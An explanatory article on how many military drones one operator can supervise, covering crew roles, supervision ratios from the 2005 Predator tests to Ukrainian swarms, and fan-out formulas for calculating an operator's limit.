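# How many military drones one operator can supervise, and how the aircraft are kept apart

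## What does it mean for one person to supervise several military drones?

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. The larger ones still have a crew, who operate the aircraft from a ground control station over a radio or satellite link. A typical example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres, which carries cameras, a radar and missiles and spends long hours over one area. Each MQ-9 in the air has normally had its own pilot and sensor operator. For about twenty years the US Air Force has been trying, on and off, to have one person supervise several aircraft at once. The supervision ratio is written 1:N when one operator is responsible for N aircraft at the same time, and m:N when a team of m operators shares N aircraft.

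The main motive for having one person supervise several drones is a shortage of people. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, note that patrols by the MQ-9 and its smaller forerunner, the MQ-1 Predator, grew by 660 percent between 2004 and 2009. A patrol runs day and night, so it needs several pilots working in shifts even though only one flies at any moment, and manpower was becoming the limit on operations. But pilots are only part of the cost. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a single round-the-clock patrol takes about 200 people, so a pilot who takes on a second aircraft does not halve the cost of flying it.

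### The crew of a conventional drone

According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator works the cameras and radar and guides the weapons. Under *Air Force Manual 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3* (2023), the sensor operator also warns the pilot of other air traffic, rising terrain and worsening weather, checks the flight path against the air traffic controller's clearance, and reads out warning messages. During a landing, the sensor operator watches the approach and calls a go-around (the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away) if the aircraft strays outside set limits. The Predator crews that McGrogan and Schneider studied also had a mission intelligence coordinator, who dealt with the intelligence staff so that the pilot and sensor operator had fewer conversations to manage.

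More than one such crew controls the aircraft over a whole flight. A launch and recovery crew near the runway traditionally handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link. Once the aircraft is on its way, they pass control to a mission crew, often in the United States, who fly it by satellite and return control at the end. Before accepting a transfer, called a handover, the incoming pilot must know the state of both the aircraft and the control station. This division of labour is now changing because a distant mission crew can use automatic takeoff and landing by satellite.

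The number of people required varies even for one aircraft. The manual allows a single pilot during quiet stretches of flight, and the sensor operator's seat may be empty above 2,000 feet. The manual requires a sensor operator or an extra pilot during phases it defines as critical. These include taxi, takeoff, approach and landing, all flight below 2,000 feet, the handover between launch and mission crews, laser use, and the final run of an attack.

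### From flying to supervising

One person supervises several drones by setting goals for automated aircraft, checking on them from time to time and stepping in when necessary. This is called supervisory control, and it is needed because nobody can fly four aircraft by hand at once. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) describe the work as three nested loops. The innermost is motion control, which keeps the aircraft stable in the air. The next is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost is mission and payload management, where someone interprets what the sensors show and decides what to do about it. Checking the health of the aircraft's systems is a separate task that runs alongside all three.

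The order matters because each loop depends on those inside it. An operator who keeps choosing targets while the aircraft stalls will soon lose the aircraft and be unable to continue the mission. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous Predator crashes to people getting these priorities wrong. Hand-flying also takes most of a person's attention. In every study of multiple-vehicle control that Cummings and colleagues compared, the researchers had automated the innermost loop, whether or not they mentioned it.

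A drone can have two kinds of autonomy. Flight autonomy is the ability to handle basic flying tasks, such as holding a route, keeping to an altitude and landing. Mission autonomy is the ability to choose how to carry out a task, such as which of several sites to search first and with which sensor. An aircraft can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, an MQ-9 that lands itself still needs a person to decide where to point its camera.

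The Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, draws a similar line in a framework published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its "core" category covers flying and navigating, with separate categories for the mission and for teamwork with other aircraft. Navigation includes both following a route and avoiding collisions. Following a route requires only the aircraft's own position relative to fixed points. Avoiding another aircraft also requires information about where that aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing, which an autopilot that follows waypoints very well may lack.

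The framework also distinguishes automation, which carries out predetermined rules on command, from autonomy, in which a person gives the aircraft a goal and its software works out how to carry out the steps and in what order. An autonomous aircraft behaves logically but not always predictably. Someone supervising several of them has fewer commands to give, but it is harder to tell at a glance whether an unexpected turn is a sensible choice or a fault.

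How much the human has to do also depends on whether the machine waits for a person to act or consent. With a human in the loop it waits, and with a human on the loop it acts while a person watches and can intervene. In an automatic MQ-9 landing, the aircraft flies its own approach while the crew compares the approach with the limits. The crew is on the loop because the landing goes ahead unless they order a go-around. If the software instead kept the aircraft circling above the airfield until the pilot approved the descent, the pilot would be in the loop.

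Human-factors researchers call it management by consent when the system waits for the operator's approval, and management by exception when it acts unless the operator vetoes. Management by consent keeps the operator informed, but with several aircraft, one operator has to answer the requests from all of them. Management by exception removes most of the requests, but the operator may stop checking. Cummings and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, whose crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor training contributed, so the case does not isolate the effect of the veto, but it shows that a veto may offer little protection when time is short.

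"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a particular function, so one person can be both at once. In the Mitchell Institute's concept, pilots would be on the loop while their drone wingmen flew and manoeuvred, but would still have to consent to any use of weapons. The Pentagon's categories for weapons cover only the selection and engagement of targets, not other functions such as landing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to operator-supervised weapons, which can select and engage targets unaided but let an operator override them, according to the official definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon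 systems* (2023).

### Ways of counting a ratio

A claim that "one operator controls four drones" can mean at least four things: four drones per pilot, per full crew, per crewed fighter, or per swarm commander. These ratios can differ widely even for a single flight.

In September 2005 the US Air Force tested a control station that let one pilot fly four Predators over southern Nevada. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes one pilot for all four aircraft and a sensor operator for each. The ratio of pilots to aircraft was 1:4, but five people were at the controls. McGrogan and Schneider, describing the same concept a few years later, also include a mission intelligence coordinator for each aircraft, which brings the crew to nine. The table compares this nine-person crew with four conventional Predator crews, using totals and ratios calculated from the crew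 numbers.

| | Four conventional crews | One pilot for four Predators |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4 | 1 |
| Sensor operators | 4 | 4 |
| Mission intelligence coordinators | 4 | 4 |
| Total crew | 12 | 9 |
| Aircraft per pilot | 1 | 4 |
| Aircraft per person at the controls | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft per crew member | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The number of pilots falls by three quarters and the crew as a whole by one quarter. A press release could accurately use either figure. The thesis also describes a prototype station with a second pilot's seat, so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency. If that pilot has to stay within reach for the whole shift, the ratio is closer to two pilots for four aircraft.

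Counting aircraft per crew member instead of per pilot can reverse a ranking. *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024), published by The Aviationist, reports that a standard crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three MQ-9s in a 2023 demonstration. That is fewer aircraft per pilot than the four Predators, but 1.5 per person at the controls, almost double the Predators' 0.8. The one sensor operator had to manage three sets of cameras.

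Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the jet-powered drones that the United States is developing to fly alongside its fighters, are most naturally counted per crewed fighter. Their supervisor is already busy flying and fighting in another aircraft, so two drones may be a heavier load there than four would be in a quiet ground station. The count is also per fighter rather than per person. In a two-seat fighter with four drones, one crew member might do little except supervise them, which the pilot of a single-seat fighter cannot do.

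A swarm commander gives an order to a group, and the drones divide the work among themselves. Just Security quotes marketing language from the American manufacturer Anduril about teams of drones under "a single human operator", but the phrase doesn't specify how many drones. In principle the number could be very large, since one order takes the same effort whether ten drones receive it or a hundred. But this number would only measure how many aircraft respond to a command, rather than how many the commander could rescue if several went wrong together.

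Ratios are harder to interpret when several operators share responsibility for the same aircraft. NASA slides on civil m:N operations list an initial goal of one operator for four delivery vehicles (1:4) and a long-term goal of four operators for 400 (4:400). The long-term goal is the same ratio as 1:100, but a team of four can assign one member to a single troubled aircraft while the other three cover the rest, which a person working alone cannot do.

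### Task, phase of flight and airspace

The 2005 Predator flights also show how much a ratio depends on the task. The system allowed the pilot to engage a target with one aircraft while the other three flew nearby on standby, so the ratio did not mean that one pilot could conduct four attacks. Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, about the unit that began using the system in 2006, also describes the three spare aircraft as being near static targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*, a senior Air Force officer explains that sensor operators could handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and that the pilot would take over for an air strike.

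McGrogan and Schneider tried to quantify the difference with a computer model of a Predator pilot's workload, which they checked against interviews with serving pilots. They set a threshold of 60 on the model's scale, above which a pilot's performance may suffer over long periods. On uneventful surveillance with one or two aircraft, the simulated pilot stayed below 25 for 91 percent of the time and never reached the threshold. With four aircraft on the same work, the pilot was over it 21 percent of the time. When the simulation included dynamic events, scores regularly passed 100, partly because so many radio and chat exchanges overlapped. The model covers one aircraft type with 2011 controls, so its exact values deserve little weight now, but the gap between the quiet and busy cases is too wide to dismiss on those grounds.

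The highest ratio a pilot ever reaches is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a force will need. In a companion simulation, pilots shared their time among aircraft on quiet missions, but every aircraft on a busy mission had its own pilot. A nominal 1:4 ratio reduced the number of pilots by 67 percent, less than the 75 percent the ratio suggests, while a nominal 1:2 already reduced it by 45 percent. These figures are optimistic because every ratio was assumed to be workable, with no limit on workload.

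Phase of flight matters because many ratios describe only the middle of the flight. The three MQ-9s in the 2023 demonstration took off and landed using the usual ground control stations, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, and the three-aircraft control covered only the time in between. A fair staffing count would include the people at those stations and show whether they were on duty throughout the flight or for twenty minutes at each end.

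The supervisor's work also depends on the airspace. Over a military range, the armed forces largely control who else is flying. In airspace shared with airliners and light aircraft, each drone has its own clearance to follow and its own calls from controllers to answer, so supervising four drones can mean handling four conversations. In hostile airspace, jamming can also cut the link to a drone. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link typically flies a holding pattern until fuel runs low and then heads for base. One aircraft doing this is a nuisance, but jamming may cut off several at once, and their supervisor can then only keep other traffic out of their way.

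So a ratio such as "1:4" omits most of what determines whether the arrangement is workable. While a pilot with four aircraft attends to one, the other three fly unattended, so it matters how much attention each aircraft needs and what keeps it safe in the meantime. Researchers describe the need for attention using neglect time, which is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend on it when it needs help. In a conventional crew, the sensor operator helps keep the aircraft safe by looking out for traffic. When that person has three aircraft to watch, or is no longer there, the job falls to planned spacing between aircraft and to detect and avoid systems, the sensors and software that find nearby traffic and guide or command a manoeuvre to stay clear of it. Long neglect times do not by themselves make a high ratio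 safe, because a surveillance task can often wait a minute for the operator, but an aircraft on a converging course may need action sooner.

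## How many drones per operator have militaries flown, and how many do they plan?

Published figures range from two to 200 drones per operator, but few describe routine use, in which a unit flies its ordinary missions at that ratio. Others come from demonstrations, which are tests or staged flights, usually with extra preparation and sometimes with simulated aircraft. The rest are plans for ratios that a force hopes to reach, or unverified claims, which rest on the word of a manufacturer or government and lack enough detail for anyone else to check.

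The table sorts the main cases into these four classes. Ratios are per operator, or per fighter where the supervisor is a fighter pilot. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Date | Force or company | Aircraft | Ratio | Operator's task | Others on the crew | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | – | Small test drones | 1:3 | Basic manoeuvres | – | Demonstration |
| Sept 2005 | US Air Force | MQ-1 Predator | 1:4 | Attack with one while three stand by | One sensor operator per aircraft | Demonstration |
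| 2006 | US Air Force | MQ-1 Predator | Up to 1:3 | Missions for the Iraq war | One sensor operator per aircraft | Routine use, by one squadron |
| 2015 | US Air Force | Predator and Reaper | 1:1 | Surveillance and attack | One sensor operator per aircraft | Routine use |
| – | Britain | One stand-in aircraft, three simulated drones | 4 per fighter | Simulated ground attack | – | Demonstration |
| 2022–2025 | US Air Force | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 2 to 5 per fighter | Air combat | Depends on the fighter | Plan |
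| 2023 | US Air Force special operations | MQ-9 Reaper | 1:3 | Control between takeoff and landing | One sensor operator for all three | Demonstration |
| Jan 2025 | Lockheed Martin | Drones controlled from an F-35 | 8 per fighter | – | None | Unverified claim |
| Sept 2025 | Ukraine, with Swarmer software | One scout, two bombers | 1:3 | Find a target with the scout | – | Demonstration, in combat |
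| Jan 2026 | US Department of War | Small attack drones | Several | Select a target | – | Demonstration |
| 2026 | Ukraine, with Pasika software | Small attack drones | Several | Choose targets for circling drones | – | Routine use |
| 2026 | Swarmer | – | 25 in a swarm | – | – | Unverified claim |
| May 2026 | Kaysant, Russia | Small attack drones | 1:5 | – | – | Unverified claim |
| Aug 2026 | Ukraine, Lasar's Group | Heavy bomber drones | Up to 1:5 | Line up each strike in turn | – | Routine use, reported secondhand |
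| – | Aeronautics, Israel | – | "Multiple" | – | – | Demonstration, by the company's account |
| – | China | – | 1:200 | – | – | Unverified claim |

Only one unit, an American squadron in 2006, has routinely flown more than one large drone per operator. The other routine cases involve small, expendable Ukrainian drones.

### One pilot, four Predators

*One Man, Many Robots*, a February 2003 article on Military.com, described a test in the California desert in which one pilot operated three drones at once. Each drone weighed about 200 pounds, and the manoeuvres were basic.

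The US Air Force's four-Predator flights of 2005 used a system called Multi-Aircraft Control, or MAC. Testers spent six months preparing training and safety plans. They flew two aircraft under one pilot on 12 and 13 September, and four on the next two days. The Air Force says the flights took place over southern Nevada, while *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, places the testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In the Air Force's announcement, a wing commander called the system a "quantum leap", although the operational tests were due to run until November.

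The system reached operational capability in March 2006 and flew its first sortie in support of the war in Iraq, Nellis Air Force Base reports. The 15th Reconnaissance Squadron trained its pilots on live missions, starting with one or two aircraft each and reaching three by July. They were due to reach four by January 2007. Three is the highest operational ratio in the Nellis account. The squadron's director of operations also valued the system because it produced more sorties from each ground station, and the squadron could have only a limited number of stations.

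MAC did not become the normal way to fly a Predator. A senior officer quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned just one console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which one pilot could control four Predators. By May 2009 the Air Force was flying each Predator with its own crew at its own station. Its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to an Air Force Times report relayed by SatNews (2009).

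The reasons come from scattered accounts, none a formal evaluation. The most direct is StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2008), an article on a military news site, which says the equipment for flying several Predators "did not work out as well as expected". This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits McGrogan and Schneider's later simulation, in which four aircraft could overload a pilot even on quiet surveillance. A Predator watching a house might have to attack it at short notice, so a squadron that planned on one pilot for four aircraft still needed other pilots close by.

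The programme also coincided with demands for more Predator patrols. In July 2007 the US Defense Secretary told the Air Force to keep 21 patrols in the air by October 2008, a year earlier than planned. He then asked for 18 by November 2007 and, in January 2008, for 24 by June. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, to keep up, the Air Force delayed upgrades to older equipment, cut operational testing and held crews over to train new ones. Those were poor conditions for introducing a control station that needed its own testing and training, although the magazine does not make that connection.

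Automation also had to compete for money. John Young, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, had criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing off the Predator. Schwartz denied any resistance to automation and said that with troops going through doors and windows, "you put sensors on first." A better camera helped those troops immediately. But putting sensors first hindered MAC, because a pilot with four aircraft depends on automation much more than a pilot with one.

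The Air Force also had a simpler remedy for the pilot shortage, which was to train more pilots. StrategyPage blames the shortage on the service's practice of borrowing Predator pilots from crewed aircraft for nearly three years and then sending them back. The Air Force trained 105 Predator crews in 2006 and 120 in 2007, then raised the rate to 160 a year. This cost more than sharing each pilot among several drones would have, if sharing had worked, but it carried little technical risk.

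Workload is the explanation with the most evidence. But McGrogan and Schneider published their model in 2011, after the Air Force had gone back to single crews, so it cannot show what commanders had in mind when they made that choice.

Air Force leaders did not give up on the idea. Schwartz wanted several Predators flown from one station "with one crew", which goes further than MAC because each sensor operator would also have to cover more than one aircraft. When the service published a long-range drone plan in 2009, he said the programme should move toward multi-aircraft control, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*. Six years later, each Predator and Reaper still had a crew of two. The World (2015) reports that Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's top intelligence officer, wanted to cut that crew to one person. His proposal would have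 kept one pilot per aircraft, but it would have meant one aircraft per person at the controls, compared with 0.8 for the four Predators of 2005.

Colonel Brandon Baker, who was in charge of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted a pilot to oversee a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones, with a human still deciding on air strikes. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that having people physically fly Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future". TWZ's *Is The U.S. Flying MQ-1 Predator Drones Again?* notes that the Air Force officially stopped flying the MQ-1 in 2018. The Air Force's special operations command returned to controlling several larger drones at once in a 2023 demonstration with three Reapers.

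### Drones that fly with fighters

The supervisor of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) sits in a fighter cockpit instead of a ground station. Britain tried this earlier with a system from the defence company QinetiQ, meant to let a fighter pilot command up to four drones. In the trial described in AVweb's *Five Aircraft, One Pilot*, the pilot of a Tornado jet controlled one stand-in aircraft and three simulated drones through a simulated ground attack. The drones could organise themselves, search and pick out targets, but the pilot made the final decision on using weapons. Because three of the five aircraft were simulated, the trial tested the pilot's workload and the commands more than how the aircraft flew together.

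From 2022, US Air Force leaders, including then-Secretary Frank Kendall, suggested two to five drones per fighter, and two seemed most likely. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said the service had expected small ratios but that the workable number was "bigger than we thought". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that he based this on tests and simulations. He said fairly simple algorithms, with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in", had reduced the pilot's workload enough to allow more drones. The Air Force keeps the exact number classified, so outsiders cannot check his claim against the results.

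Others have given higher figures. The Mitchell Institute recommended six or seven drones per fighter in late 2022. On the day Kunkel spoke, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors on an earnings call that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. He said the company had shown this to the Secretary of the Air Force a few months before. It is unclear from his remark whether the eight drones were real or simulated, what they were doing, and how busy the pilot was with the F-35.

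Lockheed builds the F-35, and on the same call Taiclet promoted an upgrade that he said would make the jet a good hub for drones. General Atomics and Anduril make the drones and stand to sell more if each fighter flies with more. The Air Force also has an interest, because its combat fleet has shrunk and it sees cheaper drones as a way to match China's growing numbers. Eight may still be right, but the people who have named or hinted at high ratios mostly stand to gain from them, and the test results that might settle the question are secret.

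By December 2026 the Air Force had ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and planned to have at least 500 aircraft by 2032. F-22 pilots were due to be the first to control them from the air. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, writes that the number one person would manage was still "not entirely clear" and that past proposals ranged from three to eight per fighter.

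The same article quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, who warned that a "massive cognitive load" was "literally overwhelming" operators. He was talking about operators in general, but later applied the concern to CCA. He said that connecting every sensor to the person who decides where to shoot could end in "drowning people in the data". He proposed an interface as simple to use as a phone's, however complicated the technology behind it.

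Cropsey's and Kunkel's views may be compatible, because Kunkel was talking about how many drones a pilot can direct and Cropsey about how much information a pilot can take in. Good automation can reduce directing drones to a few taps on a screen. But eight drones that need only one order can still send back eight sets of sensor readings, which the pilot has to make sense of before using a weapon. Software that merges the readings can help, but then the pilot has to trust the merged picture.

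The size of the drone fleet could also affect how many drones each pilot gets. If all 500 drones were available at once, they could accompany 250 fighters at two each, but only 62 at eight each. A high ratio would concentrate the drones in a few formations, so the Air Force might prefer to spread them out even if its pilots could handle more.

Kunkel gave another reason for controlling the drones from a fighter. He thought an enemy would be less likely to cut the link between a drone and a person flying beside it. An operator on the ground is much further away, though they may have more attention to spare for each drone.

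### Small drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has more immediate reasons to want more drones per operator, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Its drones are also easier to share between operators, since losing one costs little and endangers nobody on board. But one operator per drone is still the usual arrangement, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence think tank RUSI.

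Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five of them to one pilot. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported in August 2026, relaying the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, that the targets can lie 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. In a conventional raid, each bomber occupies a pilot throughout. With route-planning software, the bombers fly most of the way without a pilot's attention, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up the strike before moving on to the next.

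The pilot is responsible for five aircraft but works with one at a time, so the bombers need to arrive in sequence. If each strike took five minutes and all five bombers arrived together, the last would have to circle near the target for 20 minutes. The report describes the unit working this way but gives no count of missions or losses, so readers can't judge from it how well the arrangement works.

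Reconnaissance can follow a similar pattern. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering makes modules that let a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter, fly to an observation point, stay for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The operator only has to turn the camera, so one person can run several aircraft. The company's chief executive estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. He is describing demand for his own product, but the task suits a shared operator because a drone watching a road can often wait a little for the operator's attention.

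Sine Engineering also sells Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"), a system for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot normally steers using live video from a nose camera. With Pasika, the drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there, exchanging data by radio, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. In *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, an operator in Ukraine's National Guard said the system had been very effective against massed Russian assaults. These assaults can move too fast for pilots who launch and steer drones one by one, but drones already circling overhead can attack in quick succession. He did not say how many drones each operator controlled.

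Software from another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, takes over more of the attack. In its first reported success, in September 2025, one operator controlled three drones, a scout and two bombers. The operator focused almost entirely on the scout, using it to find a target that the bombers then engaged automatically. Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that drones using the company's technology have flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that total may include missions by single drones.

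The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mostly because the radio networks that let the drones share data are hard to scale up. The Ukrainian government had hoped to put its first swarm into service by the end of 2025. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) described a reduced need for operators as something AI could bring to both armies, not something they had achieved. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that partial autonomy has progressed significantly but that human oversight is still critical when a drone engages a target.

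In Russia, a representative of the developer Kaysant told the state news agency TASS that one operator could control five Artemida-10 FPV drones from a single console. He said the drones fly simultaneously, without the operator switching between them, which would distinguish the system from the one Lasar's Group uses. www1.ru's *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator* (2026) announces combat trials in its headline, but the article says they will take place after the developer's own testing. It also says one console can connect up to 240 drones of different types, which is a limit of the equipment rather than the number the developer says one operator can control.

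### Swarms in the United States, Israel and China

The US Department of War released a video in January 2026 from a programme called Swarm Forge. It shows several FPV drones hitting targets in quick succession using software from Auterion, an American company that has also supplied tens of thousands of drone control kits to Ukraine. The operator selects a target and the software carries out the attack. According to Auterion's chief executive, the drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. Losing a drone therefore creates no extra work for the operator, which is important because the drones are meant to be expendable. But a video of successful hits is little evidence of how often the software fails.

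In 2021, Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to track down groups firing rockets from Gaza. It is unclear how those drones communicated. More recently, the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Aeronautics sells drones, and its claim could refer to two aircraft on fixed routes or ten searching for targets, so the announcement adds little to what the Predator tests had shown by 2005.

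The highest figure is a Chinese claim that one soldier can control 200 drones. That is conceivable if the soldier gives one order to the whole swarm, but much harder to believe if the soldier has to approve each target or deal with each fault. At ten seconds per approval, 200 drones would take more than half an hour. The claim can't be compared with the Ukrainian cases without a description of the soldier's task.

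### The case for higher ratios

The military argument for giving each operator more drones starts with staffing. The Air Force said its most critical staffing problem was "manning its unmanned platforms", according to a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, quoted in Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*. One officer who was about to retrain as a Predator pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, with crews working in shifts, such an aircraft "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie".

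Drake's commentary argues that if every drone needs an operator, an army that wants a thousand more in the air must train a thousand more people. He estimates that training each person on a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. Software and radios also need updating every six to twelve weeks to stay ahead of the enemy's countermeasures, and each update can mean more training. An operator who gives a group of drones an area to search and approves any attack can also have one drone find a target, another confirm it, a third strike and a fourth jam or act as a decoy.

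Drake also expects fewer operators to be killed, because a small team can work from a protected position, use fewer antennas that the enemy could detect, and move more often. This is plausible for Ukraine, where both sides hunt drone crews. But an operator who supervises five drones is also a more valuable target, since one strike on a control post could leave all five without a supervisor. The benefit depends on whether the drones can carry on safely alone or another team can take them over quickly. Drake reasons from how the war is fought and offers no measurements of workload or losses.

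A larger gap in the staffing argument is that operators are only a small part of the workforce. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. If 20 of them were pilots, the 67 percent cut in pilots that McGrogan and Schneider simulated for a 1:4 ratio would remove about 13 people, or 8 percent of the total, and the mechanics would still have the same number of engines to service.

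Small drones have the same problem. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain. If one of the six is the pilot, five drones with separate pilots need 30 people. With one pilot for all five, they need 26, which is 13 percent fewer. Cutting the number much further would require automating launching, arming and repair as well. But Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade told Oboronka that automated launch from ground robots causes technical problems and needs more people.

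The number of analysts may even rise if each pilot keeps more cameras in the air, because people or software must watch the extra video. The Defense Science Board found that the growing volume of Predator data had increased the number of analysts needed to sort through it by 30 percent, while only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Software that can pick out the few minutes worth seeing would therefore reduce the total headcount more than a better control station would, at least on surveillance missions.

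Commanders can also cancel out any reduction in the number of pilots needed by asking for more flights. The Defense Science Board says planners expected about 20 round-the-clock reconnaissance patrols, but demand grew to 85. More patrols are a military gain, but growing demand undermines the claim that higher ratios will solve a staff shortage, because a force that doubles both its aircraft per pilot and its number of aircraft needs just as many pilots as before and about twice as many mechanics.

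The staffing case for giving each operator more drones holds only if operators are the scarcest people and the drones don't need them at the same moment. Ukraine comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it is short of soldiers and Lasar's Group can decide when each bomber arrives over its target. A fighter pilot with four drones cannot choose when the enemy will appear, and all four may need attention at the same time as the fighter.

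## How can the limit for one operator be calculated?

An operator can supervise several drones only if each one can operate unattended while the operator deals with the others. The simplest estimate of this limit is fan-out, which compares a drone's neglect time with its interaction time. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah developed fan-out for ground robots, but the arithmetic is the same for aircraft.

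### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. A robot that works alone for a neglect time NT and then needs help for an interaction time IT takes up IT seconds out of every NT + IT. Dividing 1 by that share gives the fan-out, FO, the number of robots that would fill the person's time completely:

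FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reach the same formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Suppose each drone flies acceptably for 240 seconds unattended and then needs 60 seconds of help. During those 240 seconds, the operator can help four other drones before returning to the first. The limit is therefore 240 / 60 + 1, or five aircraft.

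This example assumes that the operator is always busy and that each drone needs help exactly when its turn comes. Several studies have found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping the operator below that level would cut the limit from five aircraft to three, because 70 percent of five is 3.5.

The formula applies to identical robots that work independently of one another. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help all the others. For example, two surveillance drones might each fly alone for ten minutes and then need 30 seconds of help, while a third drone, following a moving vehicle, needs 15 seconds of help after every 45 seconds alone. Helping both surveillance drones takes 60 seconds, which is longer than the 45 seconds the third drone can fly alone,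 so the group fails the test, even though the operator would be busy only about a third of the time. The operator might help the surveillance drones in separate 45-second gaps, but that stops working when both need help at the same time.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. An operator responsible for both surveillance and avoiding traffic has to plan around whichever job can be neglected for less time. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful. Likewise, a drone that circles whenever it needs instructions can be neglected for a long time, but it gets nothing done while it circles.

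Neglect time is hard to measure accurately. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a goal and timed how long it kept making progress. The results were consistently too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave robots shorter tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood got a better fit by measuring how long robots stayed active between commands in actual use. A manufacturer that times its drone flying unaided could overestimate fan-out in the same way, since a nervous operator will check the drone much sooner than necessary.

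Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to choose which one to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If each additional drone in the example added five seconds to every interaction, the limit would fall from five aircraft to four. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become, is the effort of understanding a robot's situation again after attending to others. If they are right, improving the autopilot will eventually stop increasing fan-out, and a display that quickly reminds the operator what each drone is doing may help more.

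*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix up what a robot can do with how people behave, and that they only cover a person dealing with one robot at a time. They are therefore poorly suited to orders given to a whole swarm, although fan-out is still relevant when individual drones need help.

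### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

Basic fan-out leaves no room for delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time a drone waits for help because the operator is busy with another, plus the delay before the operator notices that it needs help. The time an operator spends thinking about a problem is already part of IT. In the earlier example, 60 seconds of WT would reduce the limit from five aircraft to 240 / (60 + 60) + 1, or three.

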